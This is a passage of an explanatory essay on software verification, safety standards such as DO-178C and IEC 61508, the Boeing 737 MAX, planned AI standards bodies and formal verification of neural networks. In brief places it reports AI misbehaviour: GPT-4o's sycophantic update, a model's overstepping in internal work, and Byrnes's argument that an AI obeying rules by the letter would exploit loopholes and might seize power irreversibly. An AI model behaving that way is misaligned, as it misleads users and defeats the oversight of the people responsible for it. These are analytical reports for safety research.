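Tony Hoare, who developed the logic that the seL4 proof relies on, raised a more awkward challenge. By the 1990s, people depended every day on large programs that researchers had predicted would be too unreliable to use without proofs. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) gave most of the credit to strict design reviews, targeted tests, fixing errors in products already in use, and deliberate over-engineering, such as extra checks for things that should never happen. He thought formal methods had played only a small direct role, but had given engineers a useful way to think about programs. In a passage that Regehr quotes, Hoare admits that the problem of program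 correctness had proved "far less serious than predicted". Some twenty years later, John Cook asked the same question and found that programs had grown far larger and that formal methods were still uncommon.

According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, Hoare estimated that professional software contained between 1 and 10 errors per 1,000 lines, yet software errors accounted for only 10 of several thousand deaths attributed to computers. This is strong evidence for trial and error in ordinary software. It is weaker evidence for software under attack, because an attacker may need only one error, and at Hoare's rate a program the size of seL4 would contain roughly 9 to 87.

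Hoare's methods also work less well for errors that seldom show up in use. The error in Java's binary search did no noticeable harm for nine years because few people had such long lists. An error that appears only in a rare emergency could stay hidden just as long and then do much more damage.

A proven program therefore still needs testing, but the proof changes what people need to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for the places where verified code meets unverified code, and these tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they had found.

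| Source of error | Does a proof remove it? | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that departs from its specification | Yes, for every input in the model | 144 defects in seL4's C code | Attempting the proof |
| Wrong specification | No | IronFleet's omission of repeated requests | Review by other people, or breaking the code on purpose to see whether it still passes |
| Wrong model of the environment | No | Unlimited integers in binary search, or no key installation in the Wi-Fi proof | Tests on real machines and networks, and attacks by outsiders |
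| Unverified surroundings | No | CompCert's early front end, or Verdi's network code | Tests where verified and unverified code meet |
| Faulty verification tools | No, though a small independent checker reduces the risk | The tool that approved programs after a crash | Giving the tool a program that should fail |

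## What do safety standards demand, and could AI models meet them?

Few safety-critical programs have a proof like seL4's. For most, regulators and customers rely on safety standards, which set out how engineers must analyse, build and check a system. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electronic safety systems in general, and specialists have adapted it for railways, cars and chemical plants. DO-178C, which the US aviation body RTCA published in 2011, covers aircraft software.

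### From hazard to evidence

Work under either standard starts with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the system could hurt someone and judge how serious each one is. That judgment determines how rigorous the rest of the work must be. They then write safety requirements and trace each one to a part of the design, to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. Someone other than the author reviews the work. Under IEC 61508, the final assessor at the highest level of rigour must come from a separate organisation.

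Suppose a chemical tank's ordinary controls would let it overfill once every 10 years, and the owner will tolerate one spill every 5,000 years. An emergency shutdown can then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, a probability of 0.002. IEC 61508 calls this safety integrity level 2.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failing when needed (systems needed at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (systems in frequent or constant use) |
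|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Engineers can calculate how often a valve or relay will fail from records of how such parts wear out. Software fails because of mistakes that were there from the start rather than wear, and IEC 61508 prescribes techniques to deal with them, with more at higher levels. For example, it recommends formal methods for writing software requirements at levels 2 and 3 and "highly recommends" them at level 4. A team that follows the list can use its program in a level 4 system without measuring whether it fails less than once in 100 million hours (more than 11,000 years).

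DO-178C works in a similar way. It has five levels, which depend on the worst thing a software failure could contribute to.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
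| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

Aviation regulators separately require catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. But DO-178C warns that meeting a software level does not imply any particular failure rate.

### Testing "A and (B or C)"

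To illustrate the last column of the table, suppose an aircraft should raise its spoilers, the panels that help it slow down after landing, if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the landing gear is compressed (B) or the wheels are spinning (C).

At level C, one test that raises the spoilers is enough to run the statement that raises them. At level B, the team also needs a test in which the spoilers stay down. At level A, it must show that each condition can change the result by itself while the other two stay the same. Four tests out of the possible eight can do this:

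| Test | A | B | C | Should the spoilers rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C.

Suppose a programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C". The faulty program passes all four tests, and the tests still satisfy the level A rule. But this program would raise the spoilers whenever the wheels were spinning, even during take-off with the spoilers unarmed. Replacing test 2 with one in which only C is true would expose the mistake, and a careful reviewer might spot it too. A program can therefore be wrong even when its tests achieve full coverage, which measures only one kind of thoroughness.

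The main evidence for these standards is the safety record of aircraft built under them. That record also depends heavily on trained crews, maintenance and the investigation of every accident, and nobody has run an experiment that separates the software standard's contribution from these other factors. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation, interviewed by The Straits Times for *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, thinks accident investigation is particularly relevant to AI because aviation investigators look for causes and do not assign blame.

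### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down in response.

Boeing had considered the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake and rated it "major" in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract the problem. Regulations forbid a design in which one failure can be catastrophic, but that rule does not apply to failures rated major, which are also exempt from the most detailed failure analyses. So Boeing let MCAS act on data from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. During development, it also increased how far MCAS could move the tail per activation, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees, without changing the rating.

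Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be wrong. Given those assumptions, the single-sensor design had met every certification requirement. The investigators also listed other causes, including a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' reactions did not reproduce a failed sensor, which would have set off several alarms at once.

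A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had evidence against its assumption that pilots would respond to a mistaken MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. The committee also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for leaving much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. An international panel of regulators found that the agency had not properly understood what MCAS did.

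None of these inquiries blamed code that departed from its requirements, so more coverage testing would not have prevented the crashes. Boeing made its mistake in the hazard analysis, and the mistake carried into every later step. An AI developer could easily do the same. If OpenAI had assigned hazard levels before its GPT-4o update, it would probably have given sycophancy a low one, because its testers noticed only a problem with the model's tone.

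### No line of the network answers to a requirement

AI developers can analyse hazards and hire independent reviewers, but tracing each requirement to the part of the system that implements it is much harder. The program that runs a language model mostly repeats multiplications and additions, and the model's behaviour depends on its weights. Suppose a model is required to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Nobody can point to the weights that implement this requirement, and those weights probably also help the model answer questions about pesticides.

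Under DO-178C, engineers must also trace code back to requirements and account for any code that no requirement calls for, because it might do something unexpected. A language model has many abilities that nobody asked for or listed.

Code coverage also becomes meaningless, since a single prompt runs nearly every line of the program. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed instead counting how many of a network's neurons the tests activate. But Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, found that increasing this count produced tests that revealed fewer defects.

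Small changes are also harder to recheck in AI models than in conventional code. After an engineer edits one line of conventional code, the team can work out which parts depend on it and retest those. Fine-tuning can alter weights throughout a network, so the developer can't assume that any earlier test result still holds. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above, though that advice was not aimed at today's networks.

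Developers can still trace requirements to tests, even if they can't trace them to weights. If OpenAI had kept a table listing the tests for each requirement, the cell beside the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy would have been empty, and the gap would have been visible before the launch. Such a table takes little work, though it wouldn't show whether a test is any good. Developers can trace requirements to both code and tests in the ordinary software around training, such as the reward code that should never have received Claude's chain of thought.

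### Standards written for machine learning

Several bodies have tried to adapt the older method to trained networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version learning assurance. Developers state the conditions in which the network will operate, write requirements for the training data, show that the data cover those conditions, then check that the network performs well enough on data it was not trained on. Data and test results take the place of the traceable code used in DO-178C.

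| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Autonomous vehicles and other machines | In force; third edition published in March 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Published in December 2024 as a provisional specification, which ISO may later turn into a full standard |
| EASA concept papers | Aviation AI that assists people or works with them | Second issue published in March 2024; EASA opened a consultation on formal specifications in November 2025 |
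| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Development and approval of aircraft systems that use machine learning | Still a draft at the start of 2026 |
| European standards for the EU AI Act | High-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants | Missed an April 2025 deadline; the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025 |

UL 4600 is the least prescriptive of these. It requires a safety case and lists topics the case must address, but it does not set a pass mark or prescribe methods. The European standards have the most legal weight, because once the EU has formally cited them, a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. They do not cover general-purpose language models, whose developers have a separate code of practice.

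Learning assurance is plausible for a network with a narrow job. For example, the developers of a camera system that recognises runways might list five kinds of weather, four light levels, ten distances and three runway surfaces, which makes 600 combinations, and collect images of each. They could still forget something important, such as snow on the lens, but they can show pilots the list and ask what is missing. Nobody can draw up a comparable list for a chatbot that has to respond to anything people type.

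### Achiam and Byrnes

Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, thinks AI developers should write the specification anyway. In 2021 he tweeted that people worried about AI catastrophe had made a terrible mistake by rejecting the safety practices of other engineering fields. A year later he called for hundreds of pages setting out how a model should behave and how much error is acceptable in each application.

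Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher and one of the people Achiam was addressing, replied in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Byrnes had worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for the Parker Solar Probe, though he says he is not an expert in that kind of work. As he describes it, the engineers know exactly what a device should do and where it will operate, and they understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They run tests mainly to compare many measurements with those predictions, because any mismatch might reveal something they have overlooked, and they learn much less from whether the device passes.

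This ideal is more demanding than the standards, and Byrnes doubts that anyone could meet it for artificial general intelligence. He imagines an AI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a cloud computing business in 1994, since the idea did not exist, and he created so much value because he worked out what to do as he went along. An AI in the same position would make decisions that its designers could not have anticipated, and it would make them too fast for people to check.

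One answer is to specify only what the AI must not do. Byrnes replies that an AI that obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, he argues, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as a 300-page list, and nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys either.

The second half of this argument leaves out the people testing the AI, who need the 300 pages even if the AI doesn't. Two auditors may disagree about whether an answer is "bad", but they can both check whether a model gave a dose above a stated limit. A detailed specification also exposes disagreements among its authors while there is still time to settle them.

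Byrnes still thinks developers need engineering rigour. The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and he thinks AI systems that could take power irreversibly will also have to work the first time. He considers the practices he describes the bare minimum for that, but says he doesn't know how to apply them. He suggests that the specification might have to describe the AI's motives instead of its actions. He blames OpenAI and its competitors for racing to build something they cannot engineer properly. He and Achiam agree that rigour is necessary, but disagree about whether writing detailed specifications now helps to achieve it.

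In the comments, several readers defended more modest uses of standards. One pointed out that AI companies already write huge specifications of how their chatbots should behave, and that these grow as the models improve. Another wanted developers to aim for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as making a single response resist certain kinds of attack 99.99% of the time. This reader argued that engineers make cars safer without solving every problem cars cause in society.

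Byrnes answered that such a result is like making a car safe on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. The same car might fail every time at high speed in cold rain. In his terms, the car is reliable but not robust, and only a deep understanding of how it works would justify extrapolating from the track to the road. Evidence from Claude Mythos Preview partly supports him, because the model's most worrying overstepping came up in complex internal work and not in Anthropic's evaluations. But his objection is weaker when a company can limit a model to conditions like those it was tested in, for example by using it only to sort invoices.

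A reader who had worked on highly reliable distributed systems suggested another approach, which is to use well-behaved AI systems to catch bad ones. A data centre will run many AI systems at once, so this might work if 99.9% of them behave well. Safety engineers would ask whether the failures are independent. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million uses. If 5% of each system's failures have a cause that affects both, they will fail together about 50 times in a million. Copies of one model share all their weights, so far more than 5% of their failures could have a shared cause.

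Another commenter recommended Nancy Leveson's method of hazard analysis, in which engineers specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, without describing everything the system should do. This seems to suit AI agents better than Achiam's hundreds of pages. For example, a developer could specify that an agent must never have both customer data and an open internet connection, and enforce that rule outside the model. A commenter with experience of large cloud systems warned that after about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement requires spending far more money and giving up far more features and speed than the last.

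### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

No recognised standard yet specifies the level of rigour required of developers of general-purpose models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led body to fill part of this gap. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the body would examine the most powerful models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. He based the idea on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that Hassabis expected most of the funding to come from industry. In September OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on the idea, according to the same article.

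Later that month, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, citing unnamed people familiar with the plan. The group's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set rules for how companies test models before release and report safety incidents, and for how outside auditors qualify for certification. Stan adds that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. No major outlet had reported a launch by early December 2026.

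The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The lack of federal oversight weakens the comparison with FINRA, which answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine brokers or expel them from the industry. Even the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX were formally acting for a government agency.

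Li Jia reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic Push Ahead with an AI Safety Organisation* (in Chinese) that the working group has not decided whether the body should test models itself or leave that to others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs such tests, but some in the industry have doubts about its funding and expertise, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Li also reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

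Competitors and officials have objected to large companies writing the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposes industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

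Other commitments are moving faster. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a declaration in which companies promised to develop and follow common technical standards, but Google did not sign it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. All three companies have signed a separate White House accord. On 3 December, its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors will probably start work before the planned authority has published any standard for them to apply.

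## Can a neural network be formally verified?

A proof like seL4's, applied to the program that runs a neural network, would show only that the computer does the arithmetic correctly, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights. But the weights are fixed once training ends, so the trained network is a fixed mathematical function. Researchers have built software that can prove facts about such functions, including some with millions of weights.

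### Local robustness

The usual thing to prove is local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input *x* if no change smaller than a given size alters the class it assigns. With a limit of ε, this means that

every *x*′ whose values each differ from those of *x* by at most ε gets the same label as *x*.

A robustness claim covers the worst case in a small set of inputs, so a single adversarial example in that set disproves it. Most of the informal defences that outsiders re-tested failed when better searches found such examples. If a correct proof has ruled them out, no search can find one in that set.

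The property is much narrower than "does no harm". It covers only inputs close to a given one, so proofs for 10,000 test images guarantee nothing about a new image from a user. It also requires only that the label stay the same, right or wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses certification to measure how far from an adversarial image a classifier keeps giving the same wrong answer. A language model that explained how to make a nerve agent could satisfy a similar property if it gave the same help when someone changed the request slightly.

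### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks are built from ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Here is a network with two of them:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), for *x* between 0 and 2.

Suppose we want to prove that *f*(*x*) is never negative. The quickest method is to work out the range of each part. The first term lies between 0 and 2. In the second term, *x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The difference is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2.

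These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property. The true range is 0 to 1, but the method ignores that both terms depend on the same *x*. To reach −1, the first term would have to be 0, which happens only at *x* = 0, and the second would have to be 1, which happens only at *x* = 2.

Splitting the input range at *x* = 1 solves the problem. Below 1, the second term is zero and *f*(*x*) = *x*, which is not negative. Above 1, the first term is at least 1 and the second is at most 1, so the difference is at least 0, which completes the proof. We can also get the exact output range, because above 1 both ReLUs pass their inputs through and *f*(*x*) = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

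Verifying a network is hard because there are so many cases to check. Each ReLU can be on or off, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2^*n* combinations, and 300 ReLUs give about 2 × 10^90. A verifier that keeps splitting the problem into cases until it has an answer is exact but can be extremely slow. Computing only bounds is fast, but the verifier will often fail to prove properties that are true.

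No method is likely to remove this trade-off entirely. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that could verify every network quickly could also quickly solve a huge family of hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test networks that each encode one of these problems, which is to decide whether a logical formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables can be satisfied. An input that breaks the network's stated property exists only if some choice of true and false satisfies the formula, so a verifier that checks the network also solves the problem.

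Better bounds can still avoid a lot of splitting. In our example, ReLU(*x* − 1) is 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 2, and in between it never rises above the line *x*/2. So *f*(*x*) is at least *x* − *x*/2 = *x*/2, which is never negative, and we don't need to split. Linear bound propagation passes such straight-line bounds from layer to layer. The bounds loosen at each undecided ReLU, and this looseness accumulates through the layers, so the best verifiers compute the bounds, split a ReLU if the bounds don't settle the question, and compute tighter bounds for each half.

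### From Reluplex to VNN-COMP 2026

Before Reluplex, verifiers could handle networks with about 20 hidden ReLUs or similar units. Katz and his colleagues wanted to check a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. The original version looked up advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so the developers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes five numbers describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

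Earlier certification work had run 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault between the simulated cases. Reluplex searches for an input that violates a property, using an extended version of the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, then repairs the error. It splits a ReLU into its two linear cases only after that ReLU has needed five repairs. After splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs, it could often eliminate the rest.

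One property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in a total of 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. A related property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice in similar conditions, failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers then learned that this was acceptable, because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. The attempted proof had therefore revealed an error in the specification. Another failure was a real disagreement with the original table, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

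Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not guarantee Reluplex's answers were correct, because of rounding errors. They proved facts about the network's advice but did not show whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision.

The ACAS Xu properties are now routine to check. The annual VNN-COMP competition includes 186 of them, and in 2026 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of just under two minutes per property. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, needed only about two seconds for many of them, helped by a modern graphics chip. It proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes bounds without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139.

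Across the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. "Solved" includes refuting a property, which it did 1,182 times. Its results varied widely between types of network:

| Network | Weights | Properties proved | Properties refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware classifiers | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
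| Traffic-sign classifiers | 905,000 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties let only one pixel change, so most of the network's behaviour is fixed in advance. The vision transformers are far smaller, but they use attention, the mechanism central to language models. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and such products are hard to bound tightly.

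The people who propose the problems choose how hard to make them, so the 94% figure does not measure the share of useful properties that verifiers can settle. For the vision transformers, they removed images that simple bounds could already verify and images with known adversarial examples. Teams can also tune their tools to familiar problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that participants had to finalise their settings before the final test sets became public, but the 2026 organisers still list reducing such tuning among their aims.

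Verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a counterexample only if the network violates the property on that input. But if no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof can earn full marks. ACT, for example, reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, although the winner proved only 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set of problems may not expose faulty verifiers, because its proposers removed most cases with counterexamples.

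The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as verifiers of ordinary software do. Such proofs would matter especially for Vibecheck, which came second without a recorded error, because its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### What the guarantees cost

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Certified training extends adversarial training with bounds on the worst possible change. Training with these bounds pushes the network towards weights that make the bounds tight.

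These networks are less accurate than undefended ones, which can label about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Ladner and colleagues list results for some of the best provably robust networks. With a limit of 8/255, the same 0.031 that earlier testers used, one network labels 57% of unaltered images correctly and is provably robust on 35%. With a limit of 2/255, another labels 85% correctly and is provably robust on 60%.

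For that second network, the verifier timed out after 1,000 seconds on each of a further 14% of images, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%. Proofs give a lower limit on robust accuracy and a search gives an upper limit, so a developer who reports both shows how much remains unknown.

Randomised smoothing classifies an image without analysing the network's weights. It makes many copies of the image, adds normally distributed random noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. If someone alters the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still largely overlaps the original one, so the share of copies given each label cannot change much.

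Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turned this into a precise guarantee. Let *pA* be the probability of the most common label on a noisy copy and *pB* the probability of the runner-up. The winning label stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28. If σ = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, then

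*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The length of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could change a single value by the full 0.64. If the attacker changed all 150,528 of VGGNet-16's input values equally, each could change by only about 0.0017, less than half of one step on the usual 256-step scale.

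The guarantee is statistical because testers can't calculate *pA* exactly and have to estimate it by sampling. Suppose 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". The tester can be 99.9% confident that the true probability is at least about 0.87, which shrinks the radius from 0.64 to about 0.56. At that confidence level, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong. The method also runs the network 1,000 times to certify one image.

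More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also hides detail the network needs. On ImageNet, Cohen and his colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of test images against changes shorter than 0.5. Ordinary classifiers at the time labelled more than 70% of unaltered images correctly. Cohen and his colleagues wrote that no other certified defence had proved feasible on ImageNet. Smoothing could work at that scale because it requires only running the network, however complicated it is.

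### Attempts to reach language models

A verifier that treats a network as a collection of undecided ReLUs ignores any structure the network has learned. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to use that structure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, drawing on the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. They worked with very small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that return the largest number in a list.

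We could prove how accurate such a model is by running it on every list. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million lists. But if we know that the model finds the largest number by attending to it more than to the others, and then copies it to the output, a proof can mostly check how the model compares pairs of numbers, and there are only 4,096 pairs. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding of the model led to shorter proofs. A proof of this kind gives a lower bound on average accuracy, so formal methods can support claims about averages as well as worst cases.

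The method also tests the explanation of how the model works, because a wrong explanation gives a weak bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations found by other means.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and a proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out pushes the answer the wrong way. If 100 leftover effects each shift a score by 0.01 in a random direction, together they will typically shift it by about 0.1, but the proof must allow for a shift of 1. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to settle for heuristic guarantees about typical cases. The models they studied also had a single layer and lacked some components that every large language model has.

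Later work has moved to real language models, but with weaker guarantees. *BlockCert* (2025) replaces the layers, or blocks, of a model with simpler versions and limits the resulting error. It applies this to TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. If the simplified block *i* is off by at most ε_i, and each later block *j* magnifies any error by at most *L_j*, the total error is at most the sum over all blocks of

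ε_i × (the product of *L_j* for every later block *j*).

A proof checker has confirmed this theorem, but the error limit it gives depends heavily on how much each block magnifies errors. In a model with 22 blocks, each off by 0.01, the total error is at most 0.22 if no block magnifies errors. If every block can double them, the limit rises to nearly 42,000, which is too large to be useful. The researchers could not prove a suitable limit on magnification for all the blocks of a real model, so they assumed one. They also measured the block errors only on sample inputs, and they explicitly claim no guarantee for all inputs.

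*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt could alter the next word produced by GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 20 of 50 samples. Swapping one word for another usually changes the prompt's numbers by far more than that, so the certificate provides little assurance about rewording.

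The method also multiplies its error estimates by a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples but let through some false certificates, while a factor of 2 produced no false certificates in 450 checks. The certificate therefore depends on a factor justified by testing, so it isn't a proof in the sense that seL4's is.

The 2026 competition also included two small text classifiers. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical questions. The researchers generated variations of each sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing those lists. A verifier then had to prove or refute that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning verifier settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and refuting 662. These classifiers have only about 4,000 weights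 each, and the proofs do not cover the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording could fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

*BEAVER* (2025) calculates limits on the probability that a language model's answer to one prompt obeys a formal rule. It starts with a range of 0 to 1 and explores the most probable answers first. If it has found answers with a total probability of 0.7 that obey the rule and others with a total of 0.1 that break it, the probability of obeying must lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Exploring more answers narrows the range. In the first section's notation, these are limits on *f*(*x*) for a single *x*, and they hold with certainty, not just statistical confidence. Developers would still have to repeat the calculation for every prompt that matters.

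### Size and the definition of harm

More computing power could help with one of the two obstacles to verifying a language model, its size. The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million weights, while the largest language models may have trillions. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) spreads verification over many chips, using the same methods developers use to spread the training of large models. This helps most with computing bounds, where the work per pass grows fairly steadily with the network's size.

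More computing power helps much less with splitting. In the worst case, each additional undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, so doubling the number of chips allows for only one more. Faster chips alone probably won't be enough, and researchers will also need tighter bounds, models trained to be easy to verify, or models they understand well enough to simplify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) simplifies transformers by converting them into a much simpler kind of machine.

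The other obstacle is that harm has no formal definition, and more computing power will not provide one. Katz and his colleagues could write down what ACAS Xu should do because distances, angles and speeds describe an encounter between two aircraft well. Even then, one of their ten properties turned out to specify behavior the developers did not need. No comparable set of measurements distinguishes a student's request for help with chemistry from a poisoner's.

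Developers could try to get around this by using a second network as the definition. VNN-COMP already has problems of this kind, in which one network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. In the same way, a developer might try to prove that a language model never produces an answer that a judge model rates as harmful.

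That statement is formal, and a sufficiently powerful verifier could in principle prove or disprove it. But the judge's weaknesses, such as a bias towards apologetic answers, would carry over to the proof.

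## Can the system around the model be verified instead?

Engineers often build safe machines around parts they don't trust. They put a simpler device between the untrusted part and anything it could damage, then concentrate their proofs, tests and reviews on that device. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends treating AI this way.

Refusal training is meant to make the model itself trustworthy. A guard is a simpler device that checks what the model is about to do and overrides it if necessary. It only has to check the situation that has come up, whereas a proof about the model would have to cover every situation the model could encounter.

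### What a guard has to know

A guard needs two models to check an action. A local model records what is around it now, and a domain model describes how those things behave. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples is an unmanned aircraft flown by AI that must stay inside a marked block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment supplies the aircraft's position, and well-understood physics predicts where it can go next.

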